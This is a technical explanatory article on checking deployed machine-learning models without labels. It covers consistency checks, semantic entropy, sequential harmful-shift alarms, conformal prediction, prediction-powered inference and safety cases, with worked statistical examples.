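Even where all 50 alarms were real errors, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. Some of the errors had higher confidence than 94% of the network's detections, so a monitor that flags low confidence would have missed them. When an assertion fails, the system can hand control back to a human operator, an option listed in Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models*.

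The table covers only errors that set off an alarm. A car that the network misses in every frame never flickers.

### Answers that nobody can grade

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the same idea to questions that no expert can label. Its checks need only a rule that the correct answers must obey, whatever those answers are.

Chess is a good test case because programs play far better than people. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Across 200,000 such positions, doing so changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. If two ratings of equivalent positions differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more.

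When Leela examined eight times as many continuations, failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A deliberate search for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on random positions is therefore weak evidence of reliability if an opponent can choose the position.

They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events years ahead. The table shows how often the forecasts broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

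| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are old, so the rates are out of date, but the method still applies. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

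A useless forecaster can pass these checks. One that answers "50%" to every question satisfies all three rules about probabilities in the table, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, rewording a question doesn't change the answer, and both sides of the last equation are 0.5 × 0.5.

### Self-correctors

For some functions, a consistency rule can do more than expose errors. A function is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and rearranging this gives

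f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Suppose a program should multiply whole numbers by 7 and keep the remainder after division by 101, but it gives the wrong answer for x = 5. With r = 60, the program returns 51 for 65 and 16 for 60. The difference is 35, the correct answer for 5, although the program never had to compute it directly.

Talwar credits this procedure, called a self-corrector, to Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993). It works for every x if the program is wrong on only a small share of inputs. When r is random, x + r is random too, so if the program errs on 5% of inputs, both of its answers are right at least 90% of the time. Taking the most common result from 11 independent choices of r reduces the chance of a wrong answer to about 0.03%.

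The parity rules from Talwar's lower bound are linear when strings are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. To test a model for linearity, an evaluator picks random strings x and y and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). By a standard theorem, the share of pairs that fail is at least the share of strings on which the model differs from the nearest parity rule. If 300 random pairs all pass, then by the rule of three the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, so the model agrees with some parity rule on at least 99% of strings.

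This certifies without labels that the model is linear, but not that it is accurate. A model that follows the wrong parity rule passes every test but is right on only half of all strings, so labels are still needed to show which rule the model follows.

Talwar's evaluator combines the self-corrector with labels that the model may already have memorised:

1. For each labelled string x, compute g(x) from the model's answers to random other strings, and compare g(x) with the label.
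2. On fresh unlabelled strings, measure how often the model's own answer differs from g.
3. Take the error rate of g on the labelled strings as the estimate. The model's true error rate differs from it by at most the rate in step 2, plus a sampling error.

Suppose a model has memorised the right answer for every labelled string and follows a wrong parity rule everywhere else. It would score 100% on an ordinary test on the labelled strings. The self-corrector almost never queries a memorised string, so g follows the wrong rule and differs from about half the labels. The evaluator therefore correctly estimates the model's accuracy at about 50%.

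The labels remain useful after the model has seen them because g has to be a parity rule, and with enough labels, no wrong parity rule can match them well by chance. For strings of length d and a sampling error of α, the number of labels required grows roughly as d/α². The method tolerates a small share of wrong labels. Learning a parity rule from such labels is believed to be computationally hard, so an evaluator could efficiently grade a model that it could not build.

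All of this depends on knowing that the correct answers follow a linear rule, or another rule with a known self-corrector. Nobody has such a rule for chest X-rays. For language models, Talwar draws a loose comparison to tests that shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions, and he cites work in which shuffling clearly lowered models' scores.

### Semantic entropy

When a language model answers the same question several times, self-consistency takes the most common answer and treats its share of the samples as a measure of confidence. This works for numbers or multiple-choice letters, but free text can express one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, therefore compares meanings:

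1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if a second language model finds that each implies the other.
3. Calculate each group's probability p, for example as its share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. It answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. The groups have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.80. If step 2 did not group the three versions of "Canberra" together, the entropy would rise to 1.47, although the model would be no less certain.

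| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Canberra, 2 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 0.80 | Right |
| 7 Sydney, 2 Canberra, 1 Melbourne | 0.80 | Wrong |
| 10 Canberra | 0 | Right |
| 10 Sydney | 0 | Wrong |

A false answer repeated ten times gets the best possible consistency score, because the score depends only on the sizes of the groups of matching answers, not on whether those answers are correct.

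Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, build their criticism on this fact. They argue that most uncertainty measures for language models are clustering methods, which sort a model's outputs into groups but have no outside reference to show whether a group is correct. They include P(true), which prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence. P(true) involves only one answer, so it doesn't fit the term "clustering" well, and they concede that its mechanism is different. Their main criticism still applies, because P(true) has no outside reference either.

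They also compared three measures of uncertainty on science questions. If each measure flags the most uncertain tenth of the questions, their overlap figures imply that any two measures share between 15% and 37% of the flagged questions. Two random selections of that size would share 10% on average. The three measures therefore can't all be measuring the same uncertainty well.

Supporters reply that consistency separates right from wrong answers well on standard benchmarks. Chen, Da and colleagues agree that it does on average, but argue that easy cases inflate the average. They propose measuring how many errors a method catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This stricter standard would reveal confident errors.

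### Doubt without labels

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) give the strongest recent evidence for label-free signals in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* They scored each answer by the average log-probability the model assigned to its words, which requires only one sample. On short factual questions, this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.86 in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

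They then trained each model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions on which its confidence had been lowest. For comparison, they trained a second copy to give that reply to the questions it had got wrong, which requires labels. The table gives the share of wrong answers among the test questions that each version answered:

| Model | Untrained | Trained with labels | Trained without labels | Questions answered without labels |
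|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between training with and without labels, but they do not claim that the two are equivalent. For some models, the test couldn't have detected a modest difference. Qwen3 4B answered only about 63 of the 700 questions, so its error rate of 18.5% has a margin of roughly 10 points either way.

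Caution also reduces the number of correct answers. Before label-free training, Llama 3.1 8B got about 390 right when it answered every question. After the training, it got about 220 right, because it declined many questions that it would have answered correctly.

Asaria and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the label-free version answered about as many questions as the version trained with labels. A user without labels could choose any threshold, but would not know the resulting error rate.

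The signal also misses confident errors. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions received a wrong answer with confidence too high for the signal to flag. This figure must come from a more permissive threshold than those in the table, where wrong answers make up at most about 7% of all questions. Asaria and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the 36% suggests that confident errors are common but is weaker evidence of how often a cautious system would make them.

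### Judges without an answer key

Many developers have a language model grade another model's answers without giving it the correct answers. Wang's theorem means we can't tell from the grades alone how reliable they are, and errors that models share make the problem worse.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 80% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts every right answer. It also accepts 20% of the first chatbot's wrong answers and 70% of the second's, because the second chatbot comes from the same model family as the judge and makes many of the same mistakes. The judge's grades put the first chatbot at 84% and the second at 94%, although they are equally accurate. Asaria and colleagues chose a judge from a third family, Gemma, to avoid favouring either the Llama or the Qwen models, but this removes only one source of shared errors.

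Mistakes in grading also distort research on uncertainty. An uncertainty measure scores well if it is high for wrong answers, so testing one requires deciding which answers are wrong. Chen, Da and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the cut-off for counting an answer as correct changed the ranking of the measures.

They recommend first testing uncertainty measures on tasks where a computer can check the answer without another language model, such as by running code. For open-ended text, they propose splitting an answer into individual claims and checking each against search engines, databases or a formal proof checker. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, the proof is valid whichever model wrote it, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Passing software tests is weaker evidence, because the program may still fail on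 untested inputs.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Researchers can also use self-consistency to train a model without labels. In majority-vote training, which they explored in 2025 and 2026, the model answers each question several times and receives a reward for every answer that matches the most common one.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 questions. On 700 of them, the right answer is the most common and makes up 60% of the samples. On the other 300, a particular wrong answer makes up 50% and the right answer 30%. If training on one question doesn't affect the others, and it continues until the model always gives its majority answer, the results are:

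| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that match the majority answer | 57% | 100% |
| Samples that are right | 51% | 70% |
| Right answers on the 300 harder questions | 30% | 0% |

The 19-point gain in accuracy is real, but a majority vote without any training would also have given 70%. Before training, the majority was slightly smaller on the questions the model tended to get wrong. After training, semantic entropy is zero on every question, so agreement no longer helps identify wrong answers.

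Accuracy can also fall while the reward rises. A model that answers "0" to every mathematics question gives perfectly consistent answers, so it receives the maximum reward.

In a related experiment, Asaria and colleagues trained each model on its own most likely answers without teaching it to abstain. The error rate changed by less than 1 point in the three Qwen models. It rose by 3.3 and 1.6 points in two of the Llama models and fell by 4.1 points in another. The models had no majority vote to learn from, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

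Kang and colleagues had much better results when they retrained their video network on the corrections from an assertion. Where a car vanished briefly, a simple rule filled in its position from the neighbouring frames. Retraining on 1,000 frames, 750 of which the assertion had flagged for flicker, raised a standard detection score from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 without any human labels. The rule probably helped because, unlike a majority vote, it added the fact that cars persist from one frame to the next, which the network could not have learned from still photos.

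Improvement on one check does not necessarily carry over to others. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Large violations of the rule about opposites fell from 19 to 5 of 175 pairs. However, large violations of the rewording rule rose from 13 to 18 of 104 questions, and those of the rule about conditional probabilities rose from 30 to 35 of 51. These increases are small enough to be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a general improvement.

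A check is also weaker evidence once developers have trained a model to pass it. Kang and colleagues' network could have avoided triggering the flicker alarm by never reporting cars at all. They could rule this out because they measured the detection score on labelled frames.

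## Alarms with a guaranteed error rate, and what a few labels add

Most label-free monitors have been evaluated on past shifts but have no guaranteed limit on how often they are wrong. A statistical test can limit the false alarm rate, but an ordinary test does so only for a single check, and a deployed model needs to be checked repeatedly.

### Why daily checks inflate false alarms

Suppose a hospital tests each day's films at the 5% level and nothing about the films or the diagnoses has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the hospital instead pools all the films since deployment, each day's result resembles the previous one, so the chance grows more slowly, but it still approaches 100% as the checks continue.

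Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with simulated yes/no data in which 60% of the answers were "yes". They estimated that share with an ordinary lower bound that should be too high 10% of the time. The bound met this standard when they checked it once, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the proportion of runs in which it had been too high at least once quickly passed 10%.

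The obvious correction is to divide the permitted 5% among the checks, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. The tenth check gets only 0.005%, so an alarm at that point requires very strong evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that under this scheme the bound did not tighten as data accumulated. Shrinking the shares more slowly worked better but still gave a looser bound than a confidence sequence.

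A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, that all contain the true value with a stated probability. For a lower bound Lₜ on an error rate, this means

P(error rate ≥ Lₜ at every time t) ≥ 1 − δ

One way to build such a bound is to treat the test as a betting game. To test whether the network's error rate is at most 8%, a gambler starts with 1 unit of capital. Each wrong answer multiplies the capital by 2.84, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.84. At an error rate of exactly 8% the game is fair, because 0.08 × 2.84 + 0.92 × 0.84 = 1. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 units, the average capital stays at 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20, however long the game lasts. If the capital reaches 20 at any point, the hospital can reject an error rate of 8% or less with 95% confidence. At a true error rate of 20%, reaching 20 units typically takes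 about 43 films.

One such game runs for each possible error rate, and the lower bound is the smallest rate whose game has not yet reached 20 units. This version requires a constant error rate. When the rate drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different formula that bounds the average error rate to date.

### The test with labels

Their alarm compares two bounds. The first is an ordinary upper bound U on the source error, computed once from labelled source data. The second is the lower bound Lₜ on the running error, which is the average error rate since deployment. The alarm goes off when

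Lₜ > U + tolerance

If U fails with probability at most δ₁ and the sequence Lₜ with probability at most δ₂, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This guarantee requires the cases to be independent and the loss to be bounded, as it is when each answer is scored 0 or 1. It makes no assumption about the kind of shift, and the labels may arrive late.

Suppose the upper bound on the pneumonia network's source error is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm goes off once the labels show that the running error is above 15%.

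Because it uses labels, the test can ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on handwritten digits and then blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or moved the digits. Only moving the digits consistently caused a harmful rise in the error, although to a person it looks like the least harmful of the three changes.

The running error responds slowly to a failure that follows a long good record. If the network's error rate is 8% for 300 days and then 30%, the running error takes another 140 days to reach 15%. The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any test does. The guarantee then becomes that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ, which is only 20 days for daily tests with δ = 5%. Guaranteeing an average of 1,000 days requires δ = 0.1%, which makes each test slower to detect a real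 failure.

### Predicting errors without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) keeps this framework but replaces the labels with predictions from a second model, which is trained on labelled source data to predict the first model's errors. These predictions don't need to match the size of the actual errors, because the method only uses them to separate high-error inputs from low-error ones.

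The method uses the labelled source data to choose two cut-offs, one that defines a "high" true error and one above which a predicted error triggers a flag. It picks the pair that flags the most high-error inputs while keeping false flags below a fifth of all flags. Suppose the pneumonia network gets 100 of 1,000 source films wrong, and the error predictor flags 80 films, including 65 that the network got wrong and 15 that it got right.

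At the second hospital, the predictor flags 20% of films. Nobody knows how many of those flags are correct, so the method relies on Assumption 4.1 in the paper, which says that, on average to date, the share of inputs that are flagged despite having a low error is no higher in deployment than on source data. In the example that share is 1.5% on source data, so if this holds, the model is wrong on at least 18.5% of the new films. The alarm goes off if this figure, minus an allowance for sampling error, exceeds the upper bound on the source error plus the tolerance.

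If the assumption holds, the alarm has a guaranteed false-alarm rate, but it can miss large increases in error. The error predictor catches only 65% of errors. If that share stays the same, the true error rate must rise from 10% to more than 10/0.65, or 15.4%, before the alarm can be expected to go off, even with unlimited data and no tolerance.

Amoukou and colleagues therefore add a second, more sensitive test, which compares the share of inputs that are both flagged and wrong in deployment with the same share on source data. In the example, these shares are 18.5% and 6.5%. Each is the share of films flagged minus the same 1.5% of false flags, so apart from sampling error, the test is a drift test on one well-chosen number that checks whether the predictor now flags more than 8% of films.

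The second test's false-alarm guarantee applies only to a rise in the errors that the predictor flags, not to a rise in the overall error rate. Suppose the network still gets 10% of films wrong at the new hospital, but the predictor recognises more of these mistakes and correctly flags 9% of all films as mistakes instead of 6.5%. With enough films, the alarm will go off even though Assumption 4.1 holds and accuracy is unchanged.

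The main experiments use the second test. In the table, "average prediction" is a simpler alarm that treats the predicted errors as if they were true ones:

| Data | Alarm | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tabular datasets, artificial shifts | Flagged share | 83% | 11% |
| Four tabular datasets, artificial shifts | Average prediction | 67% | 41% |
| US census, other states and years | Flagged share | 48% | 1.9% |
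| US census, other states and years | Average prediction | 1% | 19% |

The flagged share works much better, although the error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors on the tabular data. An artificial shift counted as "harmful" if the same kind of test raised an alarm when given the true errors, so the 83% measures agreement with a labelled monitor. The census result is closer to ordinary use, and there the alarm was rarely false but missed half the harmful shifts. The first test, whose guarantee does apply to the error rate, detected far fewer shifts, and none in the California house-price data.

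Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron on health-survey data. With the largest batches, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their method detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. Detectron also raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 runs with 100 inputs and no shift. It is designed to prevent such frequent false alarms, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform.

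Assumption 4.1 held in only about half of the experiments. The violations were small, often below 1 percentage point, and a tolerance of 1 point would cover them. Without a tolerance, they matter more as data accumulate, because the allowance for sampling error shrinks while the violations do not. Users can't measure the violations without deployment labels.

### Models that keep adapting

Some deployed models adjust their weights to the unlabelled inputs they receive, a practice called test-time adaptation. One method, TENT, changes the weights to make the predictions more confident. Adaptation can keep a model accurate for longer under a shift, but it can also make the model collapse and give every input the same answer.

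*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for such models that needs no test labels. It flags inputs on which the model's own confidence is low, so it needs no separate error predictor. Since adaptation changes the confidences, the method recalculates the confidence threshold for each updated model on the same 1,000 labelled source inputs.

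Its assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues. False flags may become more common in deployment if the model also makes enough errors that receive no flag. In symbols, with each term a share of inputs and the deployment shares averaged over time,

flagged but right in deployment ≤ flagged but right at source + wrong but unflagged in deployment

By the identity behind ATC, this assumption requires the true error rate to be at least the flagged share minus the source's false flags. That figure is the lower bound the alarm relies on, so for classification errors the assumption holds exactly when the bound is correct. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound has the same structure.

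In the experiments, the assumption usually held. With a tolerance of 5 points and at most a 20% chance of a false alarm allowed, the monitor raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photos or on satellite images, where the model's error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. When the photos had severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps. When Schirmer and colleagues made a model collapse by setting TENT's learning rate too high, the monitor also detected the collapse soon after the error rate rose.

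One exception was an unadapted model on the noisiest photos, for which the assumption failed throughout the test. For methods that adapt only the last layer, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so poorly that the alarm failed to go off under severe shifts. Using the distance from an input's features to the nearest class instead of confidence worked better, but finding that out required labels. When the assumption holds, the label-free lower bound is never above the labelled one, so the label-free alarm cannot go off earlier than the alarm with labels.

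### When the answers change and the inputs do not

An alarm with a guaranteed low false-alarm rate can still miss failures. For example, an alarm that never fires has no false alarms but misses every failure. For one kind of failure, every label-free alarm with a low false-alarm rate misses almost all cases.

Suppose the chance that an alarm ever goes off when nothing has changed is at most 5%. On the day a hospital deploys the network, new guidelines change the correct diagnosis for 30% of films. The patients and scanners stay the same, so:

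1. The films have the same distribution as they would have had without the new guidelines.
2. The network computes its answers and confidences from the films, so those have the same distribution too.
3. The alarm computes its decision from the films, the network's outputs, the old source data and perhaps some random numbers. The probability that it ever goes off is therefore also the same.
4. That probability is at most 5% without the guidelines, so it is at most 5% with them, however long the hospital waits.

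The argument applies to models that adapt in use, because they too learn only from the inputs. It also applies to retrained versions, critics and error predictors. D3M's detection guarantee doesn't contradict the argument, because the guarantee assumes that shifts of this kind don't occur.

The inputs may also change. Suppose a new scanner alters the films without affecting the network's accuracy, and new guidelines take effect on the same day. If an alarm has a 95% chance of correctly not going off when only the scanner changes, it also has a 95% chance of not going off when both change.

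Silence is therefore no evidence against a concept shift of this kind, even after a year.

An alarm's silence can be evidence against shifts that affect the inputs, but it is weak evidence if the alarm often misses them. Suppose a hospital estimates a 20% chance of such a harmful shift and uses an alarm that detects 48% of them, the rate in the census experiment. Even if the alarm never goes off without a harmful shift, its silence lowers the chance only to about 12%.

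### Testing the claim that accuracy has held up

A hospital that wants evidence that its model's accuracy has not fallen much needs to test the opposite hypothesis. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) uses a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the filter outputs "suitable", and otherwise it outputs "inconclusive". Too little data therefore leads to an inconclusive result rather than the absence of an alarm, which could be mistaken for reassurance.

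The filter computes twelve signals for each input, including the model's confidence, the entropy of its predicted probabilities and its largest logit. A logistic regression, fitted on labelled source data, turns these signals into an estimated probability that the model's answer is right. The average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy. A t-test then compares the estimated accuracies on source and deployment data.

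Suppose the estimates are 90% at the source and 89% at the second hospital, and m is 3 points. The lowest acceptable value is then 87%, and the second estimate is 2 points above it. If the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 points and there are 1,000 films from each hospital, the standard error is 0.67 points. The second estimate is therefore three standard errors above the lowest acceptable value, and the filter outputs "suitable". With only 100 films from the second hospital, it would be 1.3 standard errors above, and the filter would output "inconclusive".

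The test controls the error rate of a claim about estimated accuracy. To extend this to true accuracy, Pouget and colleagues correct the margin:

corrected m = m + overestimate at source − overestimate in deployment

(The paper defines the calibration error with the opposite sign to the one its lemma uses. The formula here follows the lemma, which gives the right correction.) If the filter overestimates accuracy by 8 points at the second hospital and by nothing at the first, the corrected margin is 3 − 8 = −5. The estimate for the second hospital would have to be significantly above 95%, so 89% is far too low. Without the correction, more films would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong answer.

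Pouget and colleagues state that the filter has no guarantee on false positives unless the calibration errors are known. This is a very strong requirement, because anyone who knew the overestimate of 8 points could subtract it from the estimated accuracy to get the true accuracy of 81%. The paper suggests estimating this error from a small labelled sample provided by the user.

The experiments omit the correction and set m to zero. In about 8,400 experiments on satellite images, accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, and the filter never output "suitable". This is weaker evidence than 8,400 independent experiments would be, because each of the 46 sets of user images appears in 630 of the nearly 29,000 experiments in total. Across three datasets, the average false positive rate was between 0 and 3.1%, compared with a target of 5%. The filter is meant only for covariate shift. In the example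 of the new guidelines, it would be as likely to output "suitable" as before.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book, replaces each of the model's answers with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It does not guarantee the model's error rate.

Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled films that it didn't use for training. For each, it computes a score that is high when the network gives the correct diagnosis a low probability. It takes the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new film, the prediction set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

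If the new film comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the 90 lowest is 90%, so the set contains the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor network produces larger sets, many of which contain both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".

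The guarantee is an average over all films, so it can hide failures in a rare class. At the NIH, sets that contained only "no pneumonia" would easily meet the 90% target while missing every case of the disease.

The guarantee no longer holds when a shift makes the new film's score more likely to rank near the top. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a closely related method on small photos. They used 1,000 labelled photos to build sets that should miss the right answer at most 10% of the time, and then added artificial fog. The two lighter levels did no consistent harm, but the heaviest consistently raised the miss rate by more than their tolerance of 5 points. Fog did less harm to larger sets, which they had built to miss only 5% of the time.

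Conformal prediction has corrected versions for pure covariate shift and pure label shift that need no deployment labels. Each keeps its guarantee only if the shift is the kind it assumes. If the right answers change but the inputs don't, the prediction sets stay the same size and look as reliable as before.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a model's predictions on unlabelled data to make estimates from a small labelled sample more precise. It doesn't assume that the predictions are accurate.

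Suppose the second hospital has 10,000 films, and an expert labels 400 of them at random. A second network provides a synthetic label for every film. Judged by the synthetic labels, the deployed network is wrong on 14% of the unlabelled films and 13% of the 400. Judged by the expert, it is wrong on 10% of the 400. The synthetic labels therefore overstate the error by 3 points on the films where the hospital can check, and the estimate is

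14% + (10% − 13%) = 11%

If the synthetic labels were far worse and gave 54% and 53%, the estimate would still be 11%. The errors in the synthetic labels cancel on average because the 400 films are a random sample of the same films. These errors would not cancel if the expert had labelled only the films that looked interesting.

The general formula gives the synthetic labels a weight η:

estimate = η × synthetic error on unlabelled films + (true error on labelled films − η × synthetic error on labelled films)

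A weight of zero gives the ordinary estimate from 400 labels. At an error rate of 10%, this has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 points. With many unlabelled films and the best weight, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between errors according to the synthetic labels and true errors. If ρ is 0.8, the variance falls to 36% of its original value and the standard error to 0.9 points:

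| Correlation with true errors | Standard error with 400 labels | Labels needed for this without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points | 400 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 points | 440 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 points | 530 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 points | 1,100 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 points | 2,100 |

A correlation of 0.8 is hard to reach. If 10% of answers are wrong and the synthetic labels mark 10% as wrong, the labels must catch 82% of the errors, and correct answers can make up no more than 18% of those they mark. The error predictors of Amoukou and colleagues explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, so their correlation was at most about 0.55. At that level, 400 real labels combined with synthetic ones are as useful as about 570 real labels alone.

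Any label-free signal, including low confidence, disagreement with another network or a language model's grade, can replace the synthetic error. The labelled sample then measures how far off the signal is. The margin correction in the Suitability Filter works the same way. It estimates accuracy on all the unlabelled inputs and subtracts the overestimate found on a few labelled ones.

After a concept shift, the correlation may disappear. The estimate remains correct on average, but with a fixed weight of 1 it can become less precise than one from labels alone. If the correlation fell to zero, the best weight would be zero. Keeping the weight at 1 would raise the standard error from 1.5 to 2.1 points if the synthetic labels still marked 10% of answers as wrong.

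### Monitoring with one label at a time

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use these estimates in the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each step, their monitor receives one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. It chooses the weight η using only the previous 60 steps. The current step's data therefore can't influence the weight, so each estimate stays correct on average.

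Their theorem limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, with no assumption about the quality of the synthetic labels or the kind of shift. Bad synthetic labels can only delay the alarm. In most of the experiments, the limit was fairly loose, at 25%.

They tested the monitor on an image classifier receiving increasingly noisy photos, and on a small language model that started to receive harder questions at step 200. The table shows when the running error passed the tolerated level and roughly when each monitor raised an alarm:

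| Model | Running error passes the limit | Alarm with labels and predictions | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Language model | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay by 20% for the images and by 12% for the questions. Zhang and colleagues ran the label-free alarm of Schirmer and colleagues on the same images, and it had not gone off by the end of the test.

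Better synthetic labels led to earlier alarms. For the language model, the alarm came at about step 450 when GPT-4.1 provided the labels, compared with step 509 when a small Qwen model did. The image monitor improved without a second network. Its alarm came at step 760 instead of 790 when it used the classifier's own answers as synthetic labels and tracked a squared error that takes account of confidence.

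These gains are modest partly because the correction widens the range of possible values. An ordinary error is between 0 and 1, but with a weight of 1 a prediction-powered estimate can be anywhere from −1 to 2. A bound that holds at all times must allow for those extremes. Zhang and colleagues show that the predictions speed up the alarm only if they reduce the variance enough to outweigh the wider range.

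With labels, a hospital can also put an upper limit on the error rate, which it can't do with a label-free alarm. In the example with 400 labels and an observed error of 10%, the approximate 95% upper limit for a single check is 12.5% from the labels alone and 11.5% with predictions that have a correlation of 0.8. A limit that holds at every check requires the upper end of a confidence sequence, which is somewhat higher. Either limit still applies after the guidelines change, as long as the expert uses the new guidelines and the labelled films are a random sample of those taken since the change.

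## How label-free evidence enters safety cases and regulation

A hospital that keeps using a classifier may have to justify that decision to its managers, its insurer or a regulator. Safety engineers usually do this with a safety case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument linking the two. Kapusta and colleagues use the broader term "assurance case" and limit its main claim to the system's defined scope. Label-free monitors are most useful for checking whether a system is still within that scope.

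### A safety case for the pneumonia classifier

Take the earlier sample of 400 random films from the second hospital, 40 of which the network got wrong. A short safety case based on it could read:

1. Claim: on films of adults from the hospital's two scanners, the network is wrong at most 12.5% of the time.
2. Evidence: the expert's labels for 400 randomly chosen films of this kind.
3. Argument: in a random sample of this size, 40 errors put the error rate below about 12.5% with 95% confidence.
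4. Assumption: the patients, scanners and diagnostic guidelines are the same now as during the test.

(A real safety case would need a separate claim about missed pneumonias, because a low overall error rate can hide them.)

Six months later, the hospital has no new labels. Its monitor has raised no alarm, and a confidence-based estimate of its model's accuracy is still 90%.

These results are not an adequate replacement for the old test on line 2. If they replaced it, line 3 would have to read "if the monitor is quiet, the network is accurate", which is unsupported because the monitor can't detect new diagnostic guidelines. The hospital could assume that the guidelines haven't changed and that any harmful change in the films would have set off the alarm, but this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

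The monitor is more useful on line 4. There it only has to support the claim that the films still come from the tested conditions, and the 400 labels continue to support the claim about accuracy. The hospital can check each condition separately:

- Patient records show whether the ages have changed.
- The image files identify the scanner.
- A feature monitor compares the new films with films from the month of the test.
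- A member of staff looks for new guidelines.

An alarm then means the safety case may no longer cover the films, whether or not the network has become worse. The hospital can label a new sample or stop using the network on the affected films.

This works only if the original test was sound. If the expert had labelled only the clearest films, a year of stable conditions would not make the 12.5% any more credible.

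The overall error rate also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose the network is wrong on 6% of films from scanner A and 18% of films from scanner B. If A's share of the films falls from two-thirds to one-third after the test, the overall error rises from 10% to 14%. The claim is then false, even though every film still comes from a tested scanner. The hospital therefore needs either a separate claim for each scanner or a monitor that tracks each scanner's share of the films.

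### Monitoring the operating conditions

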